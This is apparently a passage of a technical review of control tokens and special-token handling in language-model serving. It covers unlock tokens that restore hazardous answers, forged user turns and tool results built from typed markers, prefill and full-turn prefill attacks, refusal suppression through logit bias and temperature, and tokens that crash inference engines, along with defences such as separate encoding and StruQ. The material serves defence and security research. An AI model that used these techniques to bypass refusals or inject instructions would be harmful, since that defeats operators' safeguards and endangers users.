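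Lee and colleagues think that a model refuses more selectively when it knows what answer it would have given. To test this, they varied the share of training questions with a correct hazardous answer from 30% to 100% and kept everything else fixed. They measured selectivity as

1 − (refusal rate on harmless questions) / (refusal rate on hazardous questions)

Across 24 training runs, selectivity tended to rise with the model's accuracy on hazardous questions when the token was present (rank correlation 0.54). This supports their explanation, but it also means that the models with the most precise refusals tended to be the most dangerous once the token was supplied.

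The paper's threat model excludes people who hold the model's weights, and they are the ones who could exploit this. It assumes a closed API whose provider controls the serving stack and the tokenizer, and an attacker who sees only the output tokens and their scores. The paper says that an open-weight release would need additional defences.

### Why the token's position matters

Within that threat model, a caller might still type the token into a question. Lee and colleagues tested this and three other conditions, all using the chat template. The accuracy without the token therefore differs from the 17.9% above, which they measured on plain text. The last column shows refusals of harmless virology questions.

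| Condition, Qwen2.5-14B | WMDP-Bio accuracy | WMDP-Bio refusals | Virology refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 79.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| No token | 10.1% | 86.3% | 25.3% |
| Caller types the token in the question | 8.2% | 88.8% | 38.0% |
| Caller types it and the tokenizer splits it | 2.3% | 97.3% | 77.7% |
| Token at the start of the answer | 80.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that a caller gains nothing by typing the token. This is correct when the token is in the question, but putting it at the start of the answer removes every refusal and restores the original accuracy.

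The difference comes from the training data. During fine-tuning, the token always came directly before a hazardous answer, inside the assistant's turn. A question that ends with the token, followed by an assistant turn without it, resembles the examples in which the model refused. The model learned to respond to the token at the start of the answer, so a test that puts the token anywhere else is weak evidence of what the token can do.

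It's less clear why a misplaced token makes the model refuse more often. Pretraining tied the token to hazardous sentences, so it might make a question look more dangerous. But pretraining didn't do this for the version that the tokenizer splits into five ordinary pieces, and that version raised refusals even further in Qwen2.5-14B. Perhaps any strange text at the end of a question has some of this effect.

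Other models gave similar results when the token was at the start of the answer, its trained position, and more varied results when it was elsewhere. With the token in the trained position, Llama 3.1 8B answered 70.7% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly and refused 2.3%, while Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, answered 72.9% correctly and refused 0.2%. With the token typed into the question, Llama refused nearly everything, including 99.2% of general knowledge questions unrelated to biology. For a host, this means a document or web page containing the token could also make the model useless to a caller who innocently passes it along, if the tokenizer recognises the token there.

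Lee and colleagues also used the logit lens to see what the token changes inside the model. This method converts the internal state at an intermediate layer into scores for each word, as though it were the final state. At layer 45 of 48, adding the token lowered the score of "Sorry" by 5.5 and of "Cannot" by 4.7, and raised that of "virus" by 2.5. If no other score changed, a drop of 5.5 would divide the odds of a word by about 245. Other scores do change, and three layers remain, so this indicates the size of the effect only roughly.

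Fine-tuning without the marking in pretraining still lowered "Cannot" by 4.2 but hardly changed "virus". Fine-tuning alone therefore seems enough to install a switch that turns refusals off. The marking mainly affects which subject the switch brings up.

This is close to the experiment that is missing for refusal tokens. Unlike the model in Alagharu and colleagues' example, Lee and colleagues' model never refused, most likely because it was trained on 2,000 hazardous answers placed directly after the token. But the questions were multiple-choice, and requiring a single-letter answer can weaken refusals by itself.

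The same pattern appeared in written answers. Lee and colleagues took the version of their model that writes out its answers and gave it another round of refusal training on jailbreak prompts, which are requests designed to get around a model's safeguards. The model then answered only 1.3% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly without the token, but 43.6% with it, about the same as the original model's 42.7% before any of this training. A tester who never used the token would therefore have thought the model almost perfectly safe.

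On the evidence so far, losing control of this token is still less serious than losing control of Si and colleagues' negative string. The token returns the model to roughly its state before Token Inoculation, when it answered these questions for anyone who asked, whereas the negative string switches the model into a mode much less safe than the original.

### Tokens that add caution

A control token can also mark hazardous text without being meant to switch on an unsafe mode. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a harmfulness tag. They inserted the tag at a random 5% of positions in text that their classifiers had rated unsafe, and never into safe text. Lee and colleagues kept their model from learning to predict its control token, but Maini, Goyal and colleagues wanted theirs to predict the tag. A higher probability for the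 tag as the next token means that the text is more likely to be heading towards harmful content.

The software that generates the reply uses this probability to steer away from such text. An ordinary beam search keeps several partial replies at once, extends each with its most likely next tokens and retains the extended versions with the highest overall probability. Maini and colleagues' version, Safe Beam Search, adds a step. For each extended reply y, it computes

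p(tag | y)

and discards the half of the candidates for which this is highest. It then picks the most probable replies from the remaining half. The tag never has to appear in the text.

This rule ranks the candidates instead of comparing them with a threshold. A caller's bias of b on the tag multiplies its odds by eᵇ in every candidate, so their order stays the same and the search discards the same half. With a fixed threshold, the same bias could change which candidates are discarded. A ban that set the tag's probability to zero everywhere would still destroy the ranking, so the host should compute the ranking before applying any of the caller's settings. A ranking has the drawback that it always keeps half of the candidates, even when all of them are harmful.

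Maini and colleagues measured how often their models complied with harmful requests after further training on school mathematics, which is harmless in itself but can weaken safety training. A model pretrained on ordinary web text complied with 38.8% of the requests. Rewriting unsafe text in an educational style and adding examples of refusals and moral lessons reduced this to 20.0%. The full method, which included the tag, reduced it to 8.4%. It isn't clear how much of this last reduction came from tagging the training data and how much from the search.

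When the tag was introduced only in fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%, nearly four times as high. That model had gone through standard pretraining, so part of the difference may come from the other changes to the data. Still, the result suggests that a tag's effect is easier to weaken when the model learns the tag late.

They report no test in which a caller writes the tag. In training it appeared only in unsafe text, so a tag in the input might push the model towards such text, much as Korbak and colleagues' bad token would. Safe Beam Search would then work against the caller's tag, and it is not known which would have the stronger effect. However, nobody trained the model to give harmful answers in response to the tag.

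*MOSAIC* (2026) uses control tokens that only add restrictions. The model's parameters stay frozen, and each category of harm gets fewer than ten learned vectors, which the operator places before the input to turn on the restriction for that category. A caller who could write these tokens could make the model more cautious. The danger is that someone leaves them out, so the host has to guarantee that they are present, and keeping them secret matters much less.

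*Safe Transformer* (2026) moves the switch from the token sequence to a single bit inside the network. No prompt can set the bit directly, but a person with access to the model's internals can, and setting it manually can bypass the model's safety behaviour. The paper considers this acceptable for research but says a deployed version would need access controls on the bit.

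## Keeping typed text from becoming a control token

When a tokenizer recognises special tokens in typed text, a caller can write one without any access to the server. An operator can prevent this completely without retraining the model, but that protects only tokens with their own ID. Si and colleagues' magic strings are ordinary text, so no tokenizer setting keeps them out.

### One marker, two encodings

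The documentation in the source code of tiktoken, OpenAI's open-source tokenizer library, shows both outcomes with a harmless marker, the one that ends a text in the vocabulary of GPT-2. In the copy of the code on Gemfury, a package-hosting site, the marker's thirteen characters become either one reserved ID,

50256

or seven ordinary tokens,

27, 91, 437, 1659, 5239, 91, 29

which stand for the punctuation and the words "end", "of" and "text". Both sequences decode to the same characters. The first is the signal that the model learned in training, while the second is only a mention of it. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, point out that the request and the audit log look identical in both cases. An operator who stores only text can't tell afterwards which version the model received.

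Karpathy's comparison with SQL injection, which Willison relays, also suggests the remedy. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) explains that databases solved the problem with prepared statements. The application passes the query template and the user's values as separate arguments, so a value can't become part of the command. A serving stack can handle the chat template and the message the same way.

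### What the common tools do by default

| Tool | Version or date | Typed marker by default | How to get ordinary text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tiktoken | 0.12.0, October 2025 | Error | Set `disallowed_special` to an empty tuple |
| Hugging Face tokenizers | Audit of September 2026 | Reserved ID | Set `split_special_tokens` to true (incomplete for many models) |
| vLLM, an engine for running models | 0.11.0 | Reserved ID | Encode the content first and send the engine IDs |

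tiktoken is the strictest of the three. A comment in its code, which GeneNetwork also hosts, explains that special tokens can trick a model into unwanted behaviour, so the encode function raises an error when it finds one. A programmer can change this for individual tokens, and setting `allowed_special` to "all" produces reserved IDs. The changelog in openSUSE's *File tiktoken-0.12.0.obscpio of Package python-tiktoken* lists no change to the default in version 0.12.0. Version 0.11.0 did fix the handling of special tokens in a second function, `encode_to_numpy`, so anyone using that function in an older copy should test it separately.

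Hugging Face took the opposite approach. Its *Tokenizer* lists keeping special tokens whole as one of the tokenizer's tasks, which is convenient for a programmer who has already put the template and the messages into one string. Version 4.32.0 of the Transformers library, released in August 2023, added the setting that splits special tokens instead. That setting is easy to confuse with `add_special_tokens`, which is on by default in version 5.8.1, according to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Tokenizers*. `add_special_tokens` controls whether the tokenizer adds its own markers, and turning it off doesn't affect markers that a caller typed.

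On vLLM 0.11.0, Zhan and colleagues placed six chat and tool markers in user messages and in tool results, and all six reached the model as reserved IDs.

Mistral claims that no typed text can produce its dedicated IDs, but standard tokenization did convert typed markers into those IDs when Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) tested Mistral's Ministral 3 8B in *Nameless Tokenization*. They seem to have loaded the model with Hugging Face's software, so the claim may still hold for Mistral's own tokenizer library. If so, the protection depends on the host's software as well as the model. An operator who runs Mistral's library or llama.cpp, a popular engine, can check the installed version by encoding each of the model's markers as message content and looking at the IDs.

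The Hugging Face setting covers only the tokens that a model's configuration declares special, so every marker is worth checking. Developers often don't declare the markers around tool calls, tool results and reasoning as special. Yang and colleagues looked at the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub and audited the 256 that had a usable chat template and tokenizer. All 256 tokenizers converted typed markers into control tokens by default. With the setting on, 56.6% still converted at least one.

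The share was 84.7% for Qwen models and 72.2% for DeepSeek's, but zero for those from Meta, Google and OpenAI. Zhan and colleagues found the same gap in 255 of 400 models, using a somewhat different sample.

In Yang and colleagues' audit, 99.6% of the tokenizers also converted typed markers into control tokens through Hugging Face's function for applying a chat template. In 2024, Willison had thought that this function would probably handle typed markers correctly, but he wanted confirmation.

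### Encoding content apart from the template

Yang and colleagues give a precise condition for success. Let C be the set of reserved IDs that the template uses, and E(t) the set of IDs that the encoder produces for a text t. Typed text can never become a control token if

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every t

In the simplest case, a user types the text of a marker and a default tokenizer encodes it as the control token. This happens because the same function encodes both the template, which needs the reserved IDs, and the content, which shouldn't have them.

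The first step is therefore to make a second encoder for content. A fast Hugging Face tokenizer searches the text for special tokens listed in a table, then splits the rest into word pieces. Yang and colleagues copy the tokenizer and empty the copy's table, and Zhan and colleagues do much the same. The copy splits ordinary text as before but usually cannot turn text into a reserved ID.

Kimi-K2 is an exception because five of its tool markers have IDs inside the ordinary vocabulary, so the word-piece algorithm could still produce them. For such models, Zhan and colleagues consider every way of dividing the text into tokens, rule out those that use a reserved ID, and take the shortest remaining one. At least one always remains because the vocabulary has a token for every byte.

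Calling the word-piece algorithm directly skips the table, but it also skips the steps that prepare text for the algorithm. Zhan and colleagues found that leading spaces and some accents disappeared and that an emoji produced no tokens, without any error message. A programmer who tested only markers written in plain English characters would think the method worked.

The second step is to build the input from IDs. In the gpt-oss example, the server would write the integers 200006 for the start marker and 200008 for the content marker, pass "What is 2 + 2?" to the content encoder, and then write 200007 for the end marker. PyTorch publishes tokenizer code that does this on a smaller scale, encoding the text with no special tokens allowed and then attaching the start and end IDs.

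To avoid writing separate code for each model, Yang and colleagues fill the template with placeholders instead of messages. Any marker that appears in the result must have come from the template, so they replace it with its ID. They then put the real messages back and run them, along with the rest of the template's text, through the content encoder.

The engine then has to receive these IDs, not a string. If a later component decodes them to text and re-encodes it with the default tokenizer, any typed markers become reserved IDs. Turning on the splitting option for the whole prompt doesn't help either, because it would also split the template's own markers. This may be one reason the option is so little used. In *Token Injection*, a talk at the Black Hat Europe 2025 security conference, Ding, Xu and colleagues put the share of open-source models that enable it at roughly zero and said that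 inference engines leave it off by default.

The third step is to apply the same rule to documents and tool results. Software often inserts these into the prompt without anyone reading them, and their authors may have no account with the operator. The incomplete setting also does the most harm here. Zhan and colleagues built false tool results from markers that the setting misses. Encoding those markers as reserved IDs instead of ordinary tokens raised the attack's success rate by 9.4 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the model. No message content needs a reserved ID, so the operator can apply the rule without judging which documents are trustworthy.

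Finally, the operator has to choose between rejecting reserved strings and encoding them as ordinary text. Rejection is safe, but people have good reasons to write these strings. In *Disallowed special token found*, a developer posting as krzysztop couldn't use a coding assistant on a project for learning about language models because the files contained the tokens being studied. The developer was told that the restriction was intentional, to prevent prompt injection. LangChain's *from tiktoken encoder* shows that a common tool for splitting documents also disallows all special tokens by default, so one page about chat templates could interrupt an import of thousands of files. Encoding the strings as text avoids such failures, but rejection makes more sense for fields that should never contain a marker, such as a user's name.

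Encoding content separately seems to leave the tokens unchanged when the text contains no markers. Zhan and colleagues ran 545 tool outputs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, through their encoder, and no tokens changed. In Yang and colleagues' tests, every attack-free prompt also produced the standard token sequence.

### Deleting, replacing and encoding

A filter that deletes reserved strings needs a complete list of them, and a single pass may not be enough. Deleting "cat" from "cacatt" leaves "cat", so Chen and colleagues repeat their filter until the text stops changing. Filtering exact strings also does not stop every imitation of a special token.

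Even a filter that removes every marker damages content, because a message that quoted a marker can end up identical to one that never contained it. Yang and colleagues measured this damage with 200 tasks in which a model had to copy, identify, count or redact markers in a text. They also tested attacks on five open-weight models that had only a short task instruction. In one attack, the caller's text imitated a new user turn, and in another it imitated a tool result.

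| Treatment of typed markers | Marker tasks solved | Forged user turn succeeds | Forged tool result succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.5% | 99.9% | 33.1% |
| Delete | 2.2% | 74.6% | 34.0% |
| Replace with a placeholder | 23.0% | 77.8% | 64.4% |
| Replace with similar-looking characters | 24.1% | 94.7% | 23.8% |
| Encode as ordinary text | 59.9% | 92.8% | 7.4% |

Deletion worked better than encoding against forged user turns, presumably because it removes both the reserved ID and the text that looks like a boundary. Deletion did nothing against forged tool results, and placeholders nearly doubled their success rate. Encoding has the advantage of keeping the content intact and guaranteeing that typed text never produces a reserved ID, though attacks can still succeed.

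The guarantee held in a larger test by Yang and colleagues, who generated 16,415 altered versions of markers. Default tokenizers produced a reserved ID for 27.3% of them, or 5.1% with the splitting option on. String filters and separate encoding both reduced this to zero. The result for filters covers only the alterations tested, whereas the separate encoder can't produce those IDs for any text.

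Markers encoded as ordinary text can still influence a model. Lee and colleagues' model refused even more questions when the tokenizer split their token into ordinary pieces. Encoding also made one of Yang and colleagues' attacks more successful. Text posing as a system message worked 46.9% of the time with reserved IDs, 68.0% when the markers were encoded as ordinary text, and 64.5% when they were deleted. Yang and colleagues suggest that without reserved IDs the text stays inside the current turn, where models were more inclined to act on it. An operator who adopts separate encoding therefore can't assume that every attack rate will fall.

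### What the reserved ID is worth to an attacker

Zhan and colleagues isolated the effect of the token ID by giving models the same text in two encodings. They used InjecAgent, a benchmark in which a tool result contains an instruction to call a tool the attacker chose. They formatted the instruction as a new system turn and encoded its markers either as reserved IDs or as ordinary tokens.

Splitting the markers also makes the prompt longer, which could change the model's behaviour by itself. They therefore added a control that kept the reserved IDs but split ordinary words elsewhere until the token counts matched. The value of the reserved ID is

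Δ = success rate with IDs and matched length − success rate with split markers

On harmful tool calls, Δ was 58.2 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 60.0 for GLM-4.5 and 58.6 for Seed-OSS-36B. The extra tokens alone made almost no difference. For Qwen3-8B, Δ was only 8.1 points, because the attack still succeeded 75.3% of the time with split markers. When Zhan and colleagues turned off that model's reasoning, the rate with split markers fell to 35.8% and Δ rose to 49.8 points. Qwen3-8B apparently used its reasoning to infer from the text what the reserved ID would have indicated directly.

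The ID seems to get this influence from chat training. Zhan and colleagues tested three base models and their chat-trained versions, subtracting the score of the user's tool from that of the attacker's tool. In all three chat-trained models, the difference was higher with reserved IDs than with split markers. In the base models, reserved IDs either barely changed the difference or lowered it. During chat training, reserved markers appear only at real turn boundaries, so a model can learn to treat them as proof of one.

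Yang and colleagues' results appear to contradict this, but their instruction was much easier to get a model to follow. With Llama 3.1 8B, encoding the markers as text lowered the success of a forged user turn only from 100.0% to 99.7%. The instruction asked for a fixed string and worked 63.2% of the time with no markers at all, so the ID could add little to its success.

They then told the model in the system message to treat the user's message as data. The plain instruction now worked 4.1% of the time, but the forged turn with reserved IDs still worked 98.3% of the time. Encoding the markers as text lowered the forged turn's success rate to 50.0%, close to the drop Zhan and colleagues found. Encoding markers this way therefore seems to matter most where the operator has already made simpler attacks difficult.

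The effect was smaller but still measurable in realistic tasks. On 409 task pairs from AgentDojo, where an attack counts only if the agent completes the attacker's goal, Δ was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B.

### StruQ: reserved delimiters, a filter and training

Encoding doesn't stop a model from following text that merely looks like an instruction, so Chen and colleagues also changed the model. Their defense, StruQ, is meant for applications that send an instruction together with data, such as a question about an email and the email itself. The attacker can change the data but not the instruction.

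The server separates instructions from data with five reserved tokens, which replace the hash marks, labels and colon of an older text format. A filter deletes any text in the data that spells one of these tokens, along with any pair of hash marks. The new tokens' embeddings start from those of the text they replace, because fine-tuning was not enough to learn them from scratch.

The training data come from ordinary examples with an instruction p, data d and a correct response r. In some of them, Chen and colleagues add another example's instruction p′ and data d′ to the end of the data:

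(p, d, r) → (p, d + p′ + d′, r)

About half of the training examples remain unchanged, and a quarter get only an extra instruction, p′. In the last quarter, a false answer and invented delimiters come before p′, so the first task looks complete. Examples without any data also remain unchanged. The correct response stays the same when p′ is added, so the model learns to ignore it.

They trained Llama 7B and Mistral 7B and tested whether instructions in the data could make the models print a particular word.

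| Attack | Llama, undefended | Llama, StruQ | Mistral, undefended | Mistral, StruQ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain instruction | 6% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| False answer with the real delimiters | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| False answer with similar delimiters, best variant | 96% | 1% | 96% | 1% |
| Wording improved by another language model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Text optimised with the model's gradients | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

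The quality of the answers hardly changed. Against a reference model, Llama's win rate went from 67.2% to 67.6% and Mistral's from 80.0% to 78.7%.

The last two attacks differ in who can carry them out. The gradient-based attack needs the model's weights and about 256,000 queries per example, while the other needs about 100 queries and no weights. The 9% and 36% figures are therefore more worrying for a hosted service.

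Most of the security that Chen and colleagues measured seems to have come from the filter and the training, although they call the reserved delimiters crucial. They also trained versions with some or all of the delimiters as ordinary text, while keeping the filter and the training the same. The best attack with real or similar delimiters succeeded 1% of the time in every version. The reserved tokens helped mainly with quality, which was 67.6% with the full set and 66.0% with plain text.

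StruQ isn't meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and the harmful request is the instruction itself. Chen and colleagues also exclude ordinary chatbots from its scope, since users are unlikely to label which parts of their messages are instructions.

OpenAI's instruction hierarchy ranks system messages, user messages and tool results. Chen and colleagues describe it as a generalisation of StruQ and say OpenAI used it in GPT-4o mini. SecAlign (2025), a later method by some of StruQ's creators, trains the model through preference optimisation. Zhan and colleagues propose testing StruQ and SecAlign with their two encodings, to see whether the training removes the influence of reserved IDs or only the response to suspicious wording.

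Yang and colleagues tested two related methods, ISE and ASIDE, which separate roles inside the network. The three models they compared shared a base model and instruction tuning. With standard tokenization, a forged system turn succeeded 98.0% of the time without either method, 20.6% with ISE and never with ASIDE. ASIDE also lowered accuracy on harmless tasks from 86.1% to 74.7%. Adding separate encoding to ISE reduced the success rate of forged user turns from 26.0% to 2.0% but raised that of forged system turns to 63.2%. Separate encoding and ISE can interfere with each other, so an operator who combines them should test them together.

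### Typed tokens that crash the server

Some special tokens mark where an image or video belongs in the input. Ding and colleagues found that a text-only request containing such a token could crash an inference engine, because the software looked for image or video data that the request didn't include. Their case studies were vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Ollama. One instance of an engine can serve hundreds of users, so a single caller could interrupt service for all of them.

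They also ran an automated search for ways to read or alter other users' conversations and found none. They note that the search had no access to the engines' internals and that the question needs deeper study.

At the time of the talk, they listed vLLM, Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft as having fixed the problem. SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, Hugging Face's inference server and Ollama had not responded. The maintainers of MLX didn't consider it a vulnerability, and Meta classed it as a failure that affects only the caller.

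Operators shouldn't rely on that list for vLLM. GCVE's *GHSA-hpv8-x276-m59f* (2026), a May advisory that credits the two speakers, covers any vLLM deployment that serves models with image input and accepts raw user text. OSV's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) lists versions from 0.6.1 as vulnerable until the fix in 0.20.0. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) rates the severity as high, while OSV rates it medium, at 6.5 out of 10.

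Separate encoding should also block this attack, since a typed placeholder would never become the ID the engine looks for. An engine should still check that the number of placeholders matches the number of images, because callers might have other ways to insert a placeholder.

### Signs that the separation has failed

The token count is often the first clue to how a typed marker was handled. Adding GPT-2's end-of-text marker to a message should add about seven tokens. If it adds one, the tokenizer has probably converted the marker into a control token, and if it adds none, a filter has probably deleted it. The count can harmlessly differ from the expected number by one token, because encoding content separately prevents characters on either side of a boundary from merging. The expected number also depends on the model. Splitting all the markers in one of Zhan and colleagues' forged turns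 added 7 or 8 tokens with GLM-4.5's tokenizer and 31 to 33 with Llama 3.1's.

The operator can find missing characters by decoding the content's token IDs and comparing the result with the original message. Missing characters suggest a filter or a faulty encoder like the one that lost accents and emoji.

Replies that stop early are a third sign. If a user asks the model to copy text containing an end-of-turn marker, the model may write the real token, and the engine then ends the reply partway through the text. Yang and colleagues say this is why models with standard tokenization solved only 8.5% of the marker tasks.

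Comparing decoded text can miss a typed marker that was converted into a control token, because the reserved ID and the ordinary tokens decode to the same characters. To catch it, the operator has to search the token IDs from message content for any that belong to the template.

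## What callers of a hosted API can write

A host can completely prevent callers from typing control tokens by encoding messages separately from the template, but some API fields are designed to make the server write those tokens for callers. Customers use these fields for ordinary work, so a host has to weigh the risk of offering each one against what customers would lose without it.

The table lists the usual interfaces, roughly in order of exposure.

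| Interface | Control tokens the caller can place, influence or observe | Legitimate use lost by closing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat window | Places none if the host encodes messages separately; wording influences what the model writes | The service itself |
| Role-labelled messages | Places turn markers through the role field | Application instructions, saved conversations, example answers |
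| Prefill | Places an assistant marker and leaves the turn open | Fixed formats, resumed replies |
| Raw text completion | Places any token the tokenizer recognises in text | Work with base models and custom templates |
| Token IDs as input | Places any token in the vocabulary | Exact inputs, customers' own encoders |
| Logit bias and token probabilities | Influences and observes tokens in the reply | Banned words, confidence estimates |
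| Fine-tuning | Changes what the model does after a token | Adapting the model to a customer's work |

The order is approximate. For example, a logit bias can't put anything into the model's input, but it can suppress a refusal token about as well as writing the respond token would.

### Conversations that the caller assembles

In a chat window, the user writes one message at a time and the application supplies the rest of the prompt, including any system message. The user can still influence which control tokens the model writes, since rewording a message may lead the model to start its reply with the respond token. But the server normally removes these tokens from the reply, so the user sees only their effect.

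In an API with role-labelled messages, the caller supplies the whole conversation. According to *Preserved thinking*, a support article from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, callers send back the system prompt, the tools and the earlier messages with each new turn. The server accepts the caller's record of what the assistant said before without checking it. If the caller adds an assistant message that the model never wrote, the template wraps it in the same markers as a genuine one.

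Applications rely on being able to supply assistant messages to restore saved conversations, shorten long ones and show the model examples of good answers. A host that accepted only assistant messages the model had generated would have to store every conversation or sign every reply.

A caller can also use the field to fake earlier turns in which the model cooperated with misuse, which Anthropic calls a full-turn prefill attack. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another model insert harmful turns in Claude's voice and then scored Claude's later behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Opus 4.6 as still vulnerable, though less so than other models and slightly less so than Opus 4.5. The false history may make a refusal less likely, but an end marker closes the invented reply, so the model still generates the first token of its next one.

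The system message matters more for mode tokens, because Si and colleagues' model learned to respond to its secret strings in the system prompt. A caller who writes that prompt can put a leaked string in the position used in training. The operator could add its own string to every system prompt, but the caller's text might still end up in the same prompt. For instance, Anthropic's server moves and joins the system and developer messages it receives in OpenAI's format. Si and colleagues report no test with two of their strings in one prompt, so it's unclear which one the model would follow.

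According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, callers can also add a system message after a user's turn, starting with Claude Opus 4.8. This lets an application change its instructions without losing the cached work on the earlier conversation. Anthropic says the model gives such a message the same authority as the system prompt. An application that copied a web page into one would therefore give that authority to the page's author.

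### Prefill and its removal from Claude

A prefill is an unfinished assistant reply written by the caller. The server writes the markers that open the assistant's turn and adds the caller's text without an end marker. The model then generates its first token right after that text.

Anthropic used to recommend prefilling Claude's responses. Its guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* called this a powerful technique and explained that an opening brace would make Claude skip its introduction and write JSON straight away. A character's name in brackets could keep Claude in role during a long conversation. The guide's sample code uses a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dated June 2024.

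Anthropic ended support for prefilling with Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, 2026. That day's release note announces the change without giving a reason. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* states that Claude 4.6 models, later models and Claude Mythos Preview return a 400 error, the standard web response to an invalid request, if the conversation ends on a partial assistant message. Anthropic confirms that this still applies to Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026.

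Anthropic gives two reasons for removing prefill. It tells developers that models now follow instructions well enough to make most prefills unnecessary, and it says in the system card that prefill was "a significant avenue for misuse" in earlier models. It doesn't say which reason was decisive, but they support each other, since a feature that attackers use is easier to remove when few customers need it.

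The guidance for developers lists common uses of prefill and what to do instead.

| Use of prefill | Anthropic's replacement |
| --- | --- |
| Forcing a format such as JSON, or a category label | Structured outputs, or a tool with a fixed list of labels |
| Skipping an introduction | An instruction in the system prompt |
| Avoiding unnecessary refusals | A clear request in the user's message |
| Continuing an interrupted reply | A user message that quotes where the reply ended |
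| Repeating reminders in a long conversation | Reminders in the user's turn, or context supplied through tools |

This list includes avoiding unnecessary refusals as an ordinary use, but a server can't tell it from misuse by looking at the field. A customer whose harmless question the model refused and an attacker with a harmful question would both write the start of a compliant answer.

When a caller puts an interrupted reply in a user message for the model to continue, the model reads the text after a user marker, as something the user has quoted, and then starts its own turn. The continuation joins the earlier text less smoothly, but the model gets a new chance to decide whether to continue.

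Structured outputs left beta on January 29, 2026, a week before Opus 4.6 arrived. The caller supplies a schema for the reply, and the server constrains the reply to fit it. The caller no longer chooses the opening words but still has some control over their form. Unless the host makes an exception, a reply that must be valid JSON can't open with an ordinary refusal sentence. Requiring a single-letter answer weakened refusals in Llama 3.1 8B, so a host that replaces prefill with schemas should test refusals with a schema in place.

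The API restricts prefill, but the model can still continue a reply that someone else has begun. Anthropic kept prefill for the automated auditor that tests Opus 4.6 because it helps draw out information about the model. The auditor can also invent tool results, rewind a conversation and have the model continue in roles other than the assistant's. Anthropic tells the scoring model that whatever follows a prefill creates no opportunity for real-world misuse, since outside callers can't send one. That is reasonable as long as every public route to the model has the same restriction.

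Anthropic's older models still accept prefills. These include Claude Haiku 4.5, even though Anthropic includes it in its guidance for current models. A company that uses Haiku 4.5 for simple tasks and a newer model for difficult ones could prefill responses only on Haiku 4.5.

Separate encoding can't replace this restriction. It would stop a caller from putting a respond token in the prefill, but the caller could still put ordinary words where the model would have chosen between refusing and answering. Lee and colleagues' token might also still have some effect in the prefill after being split into ordinary pieces, since they tested the split version only in the question.

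### Raw text and token IDs

A raw completion interface takes one string and continues it, so the caller writes the template as well as the content, as some of Microsoft's early customers did with ChatML. If the tokenizer recognises special tokens in that string, the caller can write a system turn, a respond token or any other marker that has a text form.

Separate encoding doesn't work here, because nothing in the string shows which parts are template and which are content. If the host encoded everything as ordinary text, the caller couldn't produce a valid chat prompt. Closing the interface would mostly affect people who work with base models, which have no chat template, and researchers who need to vary the template. Anthropic calls its version a legacy API and dropped it from its Python library on August 20, 2026, but the server may still accept such requests.

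An interface that takes token IDs skips the tokenizer, so the caller can send any ID in the vocabulary, including dedicated ones that no typed text can produce. Separate encoding depends on the same interface, because its protection is lost unless the engine receives IDs. That's no problem when the encoder and the engine both run on the host's servers, but a customer who rents an engine and runs the encoder elsewhere has to send IDs from outside.

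The host could then accept structural tokens from that customer and reject the IDs of refusal and mode tokens. Checking IDs is more reliable than filtering text, because an ID has no alternative spellings. However, the check covers only the tokens that someone has identified as safety-relevant. A customer who can write turn markers can also still leave an assistant turn open, which amounts to a prefill.

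### Scores, sampling settings and training

A caller with a logit bias can raise or lower the odds of a refusal token as far as the host's limits allow. Temperature, a more familiar setting, has a similar but weaker effect. It divides every score by a number τ before sampling. If nearly all the probability is on the refusal and respond tokens, the odds of refusal become

p′ / (1 − p′) = (p / (1 − p))^(1/τ)

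A refusal probability of 95% falls to 81% at a temperature of 2, so the chance of another opening almost quadruples. At a temperature of 0.5, the refusal probability rises to 99.7%.

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* says that its compatibility layer, which accepts requests in OpenAI's format, caps temperature at 1, so callers can't use a high temperature to avoid refusals. Claude 4.7 and later models also reject temperatures below 1, which usually make a likely refusal even more likely. The layer ignores logit bias.

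Token probabilities let the caller observe a model's choice without changing it. A single request could show that the model had come close to answering instead of refusing, which would help an attacker compare different wordings. Customers use the same probabilities to judge how confident the model is in a label, and would also need them to choose a refusal threshold from test questions.

A host can leave control tokens out of the list it returns, but the other probabilities may still reveal them. If the caller sees the probability of every ordinary token, then

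p(all control tokens) = 1 − Σ p(ordinary tokens)

In a refusal-token model, most of the first token's probability would be missing from the list of visible probabilities, though the caller couldn't tell how it was divided between refusing and answering. If only one token is hidden, such as Xhonneux and colleagues' red flag, the missing probability could be close to that token's exact probability. If the list includes only the most likely tokens, the missing probability is an upper limit on the hidden token's probability. The host can remove the leak by rescaling the visible probabilities to add up to one.

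Fine-tuning gives callers the most influence because it changes how the model responds to the control tokens. A customer who sends only role-labelled examples, with the host's template adding all the markers, can still make the model less likely to keep refusing once it has started to, as in the coding model fine-tuned on harmful data. Training on harmless examples can also weaken refusals, so the host has to test the resulting model as well as screen the examples. A host could avoid the problem by not offering fine-tuning, but instructions alone may not reliably produce the style or specialised behaviour some customers need.

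### Reasoning that callers can return but not edit

Claude can reason before it answers, which Anthropic calls thinking. On Claude Opus 5, callers could turn thinking off at effort settings up to "high". On Opus 5.5 the same request returns an error, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, which advises callers to lower the effort setting instead. Anthropic doesn't explain the change there. It most disadvantages callers who wanted the fastest and cheapest replies.

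The thinking setting seems to affect safety, since an automated audit of Opus 4.6 found that turning thinking off made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Anthropic doesn't publish its template, so outsiders can't tell whether the setting inserts a control token, but callers could use it rather like a mode token with a public name.

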